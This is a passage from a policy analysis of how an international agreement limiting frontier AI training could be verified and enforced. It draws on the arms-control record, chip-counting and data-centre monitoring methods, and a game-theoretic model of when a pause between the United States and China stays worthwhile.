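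| | Authoritarian governments | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Secret violation | Soviet biological weapons; a Soviet radar that broke a missile-defence treaty; Russia's 9M729 missile | German rearmament in the 1920s; toxin that the CIA kept despite Nixon's order |
| Compliance | Soviet destruction of 1,846 missiles; Russian cuts under START I and New START | American destruction of 846 missiles and of its biological weapons |
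| Open withdrawal | Japan from the naval treaties in 1936; Russia from the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023 | The United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran deal in 2018 and the INF Treaty in 2019 |

On this record, authoritarian states have committed the larger secret violations. The CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, while the Soviet Union's Biopreparat ran a biological weapons program on an industrial scale. A Senate committee publicly exposed the CIA's stockpile in 1975, within about five years of the order to destroy it, but no Soviet parliament or newspaper could have exposed Biopreparat. Weimar Germany is a partial exception. It was a democracy with a free press and still hid tank and aircraft training in the Soviet Union, though it was evading limits imposed by the victors of the First World War.

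Democracies, chiefly the United States, have more often left agreements openly. This may be nearly as bad for the other party as cheating, though it at least gives them a warning. Statistical studies of military alliances, a related subject, have produced conflicting results about which governments are more dependable. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to break their alliance commitments in wartime, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies were less reliable allies.

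The same government could also cheat on one treaty and keep another. While Biopreparat was making anthrax, the Soviet Union let American inspectors watch it destroy missiles. It had promised to give up both, but only the missile treaty provided for inspections. A government could also reverse a violation after being caught. American satellites found the illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and after six years of complaints the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

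Authoritarian government may matter more for whether a state will accept inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that a closed state keeps more secrets near the places inspectors need to see. Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that both protected him and concealed weapons work. American intelligence had in fact penetrated the inspection teams, and Washington was trying to overthrow him. US officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded a country that was largely complying. Treating a Chinese refusal of inspections as proof of cheating could repeat that mistake.

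China stopped announced nuclear tests in 1996 and accepts inspections under the treaty banning chemical weapons, but it has never agreed to limit the number of its missiles or warheads, so there is no experience to show whether it would comply with such a limit. The Soviet case suggests that China's compliance would depend less on its type of government than on what inspectors could see.

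## What could be verified in an agreement on AI

Inspectors could see the chips and large data centres behind a frontier model much more easily than the research that went into it. Premise 5, that no enforceable agreement can make restraint mutual, is therefore less convincing for a limit on large training runs than for a limit on AI progress as a whole.

### AI and nuclear weapons compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
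|---|---|---|
| Scarcity of inputs | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come only from large plants | Advanced chips are hard to make, but millions are already in use |
| Visibility of facilities | Large plants, though governments have hidden some for years | Large data centres are easy to find, but small clusters fit in an office |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them for almost nothing |
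| Civilian use | Mainly electricity | Most of the economy |
| Speed of change | The essential materials are the same as in 1945 | Methods and hardware change every year |
| Number of suppliers | A few countries sell reactors and fuel | A handful of companies make the best chips, and one makes the most advanced printing machines |

The small number of chip suppliers is the most encouraging feature for an agreement, because inspectors could track chips from the factories that make them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also suggests monitoring the three companies that supply chip design software.

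The most discouraging problem is that a thief who steals an AI model can run as many copies as his chips allow. Hatz reports that even advocates of controlling compute admit that nuclear weapons pose no such problem, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Her review also notes that private companies lead AI development, and that no event has united governments about the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did about those of the bomb.

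Fast progress makes it hard to write a limit that lasts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in 14 years. It recommends that an expert panel regularly revise any limit, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

### Telling military from civilian use

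*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that AI's many civilian uses make arms control harder in two ways. If a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to get close to tell them apart. If armies and companies also use the technology for many purposes, inspectors who get close will learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper classifies 24 weapons technologies by how alike their military and civilian versions are and how widely they are used, then compares the attempts to limit them.

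| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

States could tolerate nuclear inspections because an inspector at a power station learns little about the host's army. In 1967, officials in West Germany feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear companies, but raised no wider security concern.

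The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Only inspections could have settled such disputes, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would expose too much about American military and civilian satellites.

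Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as satellites and predict "insurmountable challenges" for attempts to control it. This is a serious warning about military AI, but it applies less well to a limit on all training above a certain size, because inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. They would still be working close to a company's model parameters and customer data, so inspections could still expose secrets.

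Governments can also make a technology easier to inspect. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, and American analysts could easily tell them apart from satellite launchers. The United States and China could keep military AI in separate data centres, which would let inspectors into the civilian ones at less risk.

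### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Two studies describe verification methods in the most detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other if each had the resources and the will to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country was using its declared chips as it claimed and had no large undeclared stock.

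1. Counting chips: Each government declares its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors visit, count them and install cameras to make sure they stay there. They also monitor chip factories, so that new chips enter the count before anyone can hide them.
2. Monitoring data centres: Inspectors set aside sites that could not support a large training run. Operators of the rest keep a record of what their chips do, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for nearly all the time available.
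3. Checking training records: The developer keeps its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model's parameters. Inspectors repeat parts of the training from one snapshot and see whether they arrive at the next.
4. Installing devices: Security features inside the chips can record their work. Equipment beside them can intercept the data that passes between them or measure how much power they use.
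5. Asking people: Inspectors interview staff, whistleblowers report violations and intelligence agencies look for whatever the other methods miss.

Chips could eventually report their own location. A server would send a chip a signal, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the server would time the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second would mean the chip is no more than 150 km from the server. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the reply from somewhere else, so the method needs chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

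The accounting in step 2 resembles the accounting at a nuclear plant. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which gives it 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and that inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The operator could have hidden the other 432,000 chip-hours. A training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, takes about 7 million chip-hours if the chips work at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Hiding that run would take about sixteen such data centres, and their engineers would have to be able to train a single model across all of them. Because of this possibility, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor quite small sites.

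One proposal is to limit the data connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge updates, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside could therefore serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code.

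Repeating parts of the training is harder to arrange. The United States and China would not send their developers' code, such as Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, to each other's data centres. They would need a site that both trusted to leak nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A dishonest developer might also design its code and data to pass the check.

### Six layers of verification

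Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers could make up for one another's failures. For example, if each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would have an 88 per cent chance, and the three that rely on people would together have a 66 per cent chance.

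Those figures assume that the layers fail independently, but they may not. A government that recruited only loyal staff for a secret project would weaken whistleblowing and interviews at the same time. An undeclared data centre would have no sensors or approved chips. The report is a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

The methods are at very different stages.

| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
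|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now | Inspectors need access and may miss undeclared chips |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable now | They depend on people who may be loyal or frightened |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Small changes to existing technology | Inspectors must keep watching the equipment |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test one version | Someone has to install it on very large numbers of chips |
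| Chips that report their location | Needs better chip security | A stolen key defeats it |
| Repeating parts of the training | Needs research and a site both sides trust | Developers may find ways to fool it |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of research and development, and that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In November 2024 they estimated that the secure processor would take under two years. In 2026 Scher still listed checks on what chips are doing among the methods that need significant research. Such estimates count from when the work is funded, so governments that wait until they want an agreement will have to rely mainly on inspectors and informants.

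### What would escape

Every method of monitoring chips depends on knowing where they are. The earlier estimate of Chinese compute, which includes chips rented abroad, ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, so Beijing could leave a million out of its declaration and still report a believable number. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

AI research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. If an agreement limited only compute, researchers could therefore keep making models more capable. If, for illustration, better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a developer that stayed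 within the original limit could train a model that would have needed eight times as much compute when the agreement was signed.

Scher therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, and lists 28 possible mechanisms. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit where researchers have drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, but he is uncertain how well such a ban could be verified. One of his more promising ideas relies on the fact that many methods work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Inspectors would review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still make a discovery, but would have trouble using it in a large model without being detected.

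Needing staff also makes a secret project easier to detect. Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, so a government trying to cheat would have to recruit from a fairly small group. He guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on such research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Once AI systems can do most of the research, however, a secret project will still need chips but hardly any staff who might reveal it. Methods that rely on informants may therefore work well for only a few more years.

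An agreement also can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Military uses also escape verification, because an army can run a small model on a drone. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that inspectors might check, but their methods are meant for work on thousands of chips, and the host government would have to let the inspectors in. For weapons, some of the scholars Hatz reviews would limit narrow, well-defined capabilities and rely on norms and openness where formal verification is impossible.

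### Gan's agreement game

Even good inspections help only if they discover cheating while there is still time to respond. Gan models this with two countries, a leader and a follower, that have agreed to pause the development of more capable models. Each can keep the pause or secretly advance. These are the payoffs to either country before it pays for monitoring:

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
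|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 (cooperation) | 0.6 (waiting) |
| It advances | 3.2 (breakout) | 1.0 (race) |

Gan calculates these numbers by assigning a value of 1 to survival and 4 to strategic control. The countries split the value of control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both cooperate by pausing, each therefore receives 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

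Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing gives it 3.2 rather than 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 rather than 0.6 if the other also advances. Both therefore race and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

Suppose now that monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the other country has a response window of *w* months before it is too late to act. The chance that the cheat escapes detection for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development and both get the race payoff. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

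2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)).

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The window *w* is 12 months at the start of the pause, the catch-up time explained earlier, so *m* must be at least 0.032.

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will join unless its payoff from cooperating, 2.5 − 27*m*, is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

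This requires surprisingly weak monitoring. A 32 per cent chance of discovering a cheat in time is enough, because even a small chance of losing a good agreement makes cheating unattractive. A government might not find that reassuring, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, *m* would have to be 0.19, which would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. In this example, the two countries can still gain from an agreement with enough monitoring to deter a rational cheat, but the monitoring needed to be confident of catching one would outweigh the gains.

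### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts after two years has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. He also assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so with 16 times the compute the follower's own research would go four times as fast. Its learning from the leader does not speed up in the same way, so its catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74. The gap between their models is unchanged, but the leader has much less time to respond.

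| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the payoff falls to the 1.0 that each country would get from racing. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A lasts five years.

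Making monitoring cheaper is one of the best ways to extend the agreement. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a finding, cooperation is eight months shorter. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5.

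Slower growth in compute would help too. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. A limit on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include in their plan for a global pause, would slow that growth. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the window in the model would stop shrinking.

An American lead large enough to make the United States feel safe signing an agreement may leave China with too little reason to sign. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the baseline cost. Chip controls that keep China short of compute therefore give the United States more time to respond. But if the leader would end up with 60 per cent of strategic control in a race, rather than half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and the agreement fails after 2.9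 months.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Gan assumed values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 illustrates his argument and is not a forecast. He also counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader, even though in his simulation a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced stage first. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, which premise 4 also assumes.

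The result also depends on each country believing that the other would resume development after discovering a violation. In Gan's broader simulation, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the game uses that figure, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume development becomes credible only after six months of safety research. Cooperation is then possible for about four months. When the risk is 28 per cent, countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement ends almost at once. An agreement of useful length seems to require governments that fear AI enough to pause but not so much that they would refuse to race again.

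The game leaves out several real difficulties. It assumes that every finding is true and public, so a faulty sensor cannot restart a race. It includes the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the risk that inspectors learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason such agreements are rare. Even in the game, countries that have signed may both cheat if each expects the other to. Still, Gan shows that an agreement can be possible despite the temptation to cheat, if monitoring takes little money and effort and the response to cheating is quick.

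### Enforcement and its dangers

Resuming development is the simplest response to a violation, and either country can do it without permission. It is also dangerous, because it restarts the race with far more compute than either country had when the pause began. A government might resume in response to an ambiguous finding, which would give its rival a strong reason to follow.

Sanctions are slower and, judging by the nuclear record, mostly deter governments that depend on the country threatening to impose them. The United States and China depend on each other for some things, but each has shown that it will retaliate. Either could also veto UN Security Council action. A dispute over a suspected training run could easily become a trade war that ended the inspections.

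Chip denial could be faster if the agreement provided for it in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues list, among other mechanisms, a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a violator's data centres, but could also use that power in an unrelated dispute. The Fable 5 order alarmed even some of America's allies, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept American control of the licences. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which reduces the risk of abuse but could let a violator's allies block it.

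The most extreme proposal is to threaten data centres. Hatz describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from Hendrycks and colleagues in which each country deters the other from seeking dominance by being able to disable its AI infrastructure. Other scholars in her review suggest protecting such infrastructure by threatening to retaliate if it is attacked. If both threats are credible, a strike on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Even the threat of a strike would give each government a reason to hide and scatter its chips, which would make verification harder. An actual attack could end most inspections, as happened in Iran.

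### Who would have to join

An agreement on frontier training could start with very few members. The United States and China have nearly all the frontier developers, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control much of the chip supply. Countries that host large data centres for foreign customers, such as Malaysia, would have to admit inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to consent.

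Russia and Iran might not need to sign an agreement, because neither can make advanced chips and Russia already depends on China for chips and models. If Washington and Beijing enforced controls on chip sales, rentals and new open-weight models, Russia and Iran would struggle to train anything near the frontier. The controls would not affect the models and drones they already had.

This would depend on China, which sided with Iran at the IAEA in 2026 and would probably want something in return for cutting off either country. A Chinese or American company might also secretly build a data centre in a country outside the agreement, so members would have to count the chips they sold to outsiders as carefully as their own.

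"Chips for Peace", one proposal in Hatz's review, would restrict sales to non-members and offer members a broad share of AI's benefits. Members would also commit to regulating their own frontier developers. The proposal would face the same complaint of unfairness as the NPT, and poorer countries would want to see the benefits before accepting the limits.

### What domestic law contributes

A government can promise only what it can require of its own companies. To declare its chips, it needs a law requiring their owners to report them. To admit inspectors, it needs a right of entry to private data centres and rules that protect what the inspectors see. To comply with a limit on training, it needs the power to stop a company that is about to exceed it.

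Neither the United States nor China has given itself all these powers, and the rules described earlier set no limit on training in either country. Xi could presumably order Chinese developers to stop, but foreign inspectors would need a written rule to compare with what the developers were doing.

Scher's example draft agreement makes each government responsible for prohibiting and preventing banned research on its own territory. He suggests protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and paying them a share of any penalties, as the American financial regulator does. A judge from another country, appointed with the host's consent, could approve search warrants, but both American and Chinese law would have to change to allow this.

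Scher and Thiergart note that many verification methods also work for domestic regulation, so a government could test them on its own companies before it had a treaty. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators on similar terms. Such trials would show what monitoring costs, which secrets it exposes and how often it raises false alarms. They might also make monitoring cheaper, and in Gan's example halving the cost extends cooperation by more than a year.
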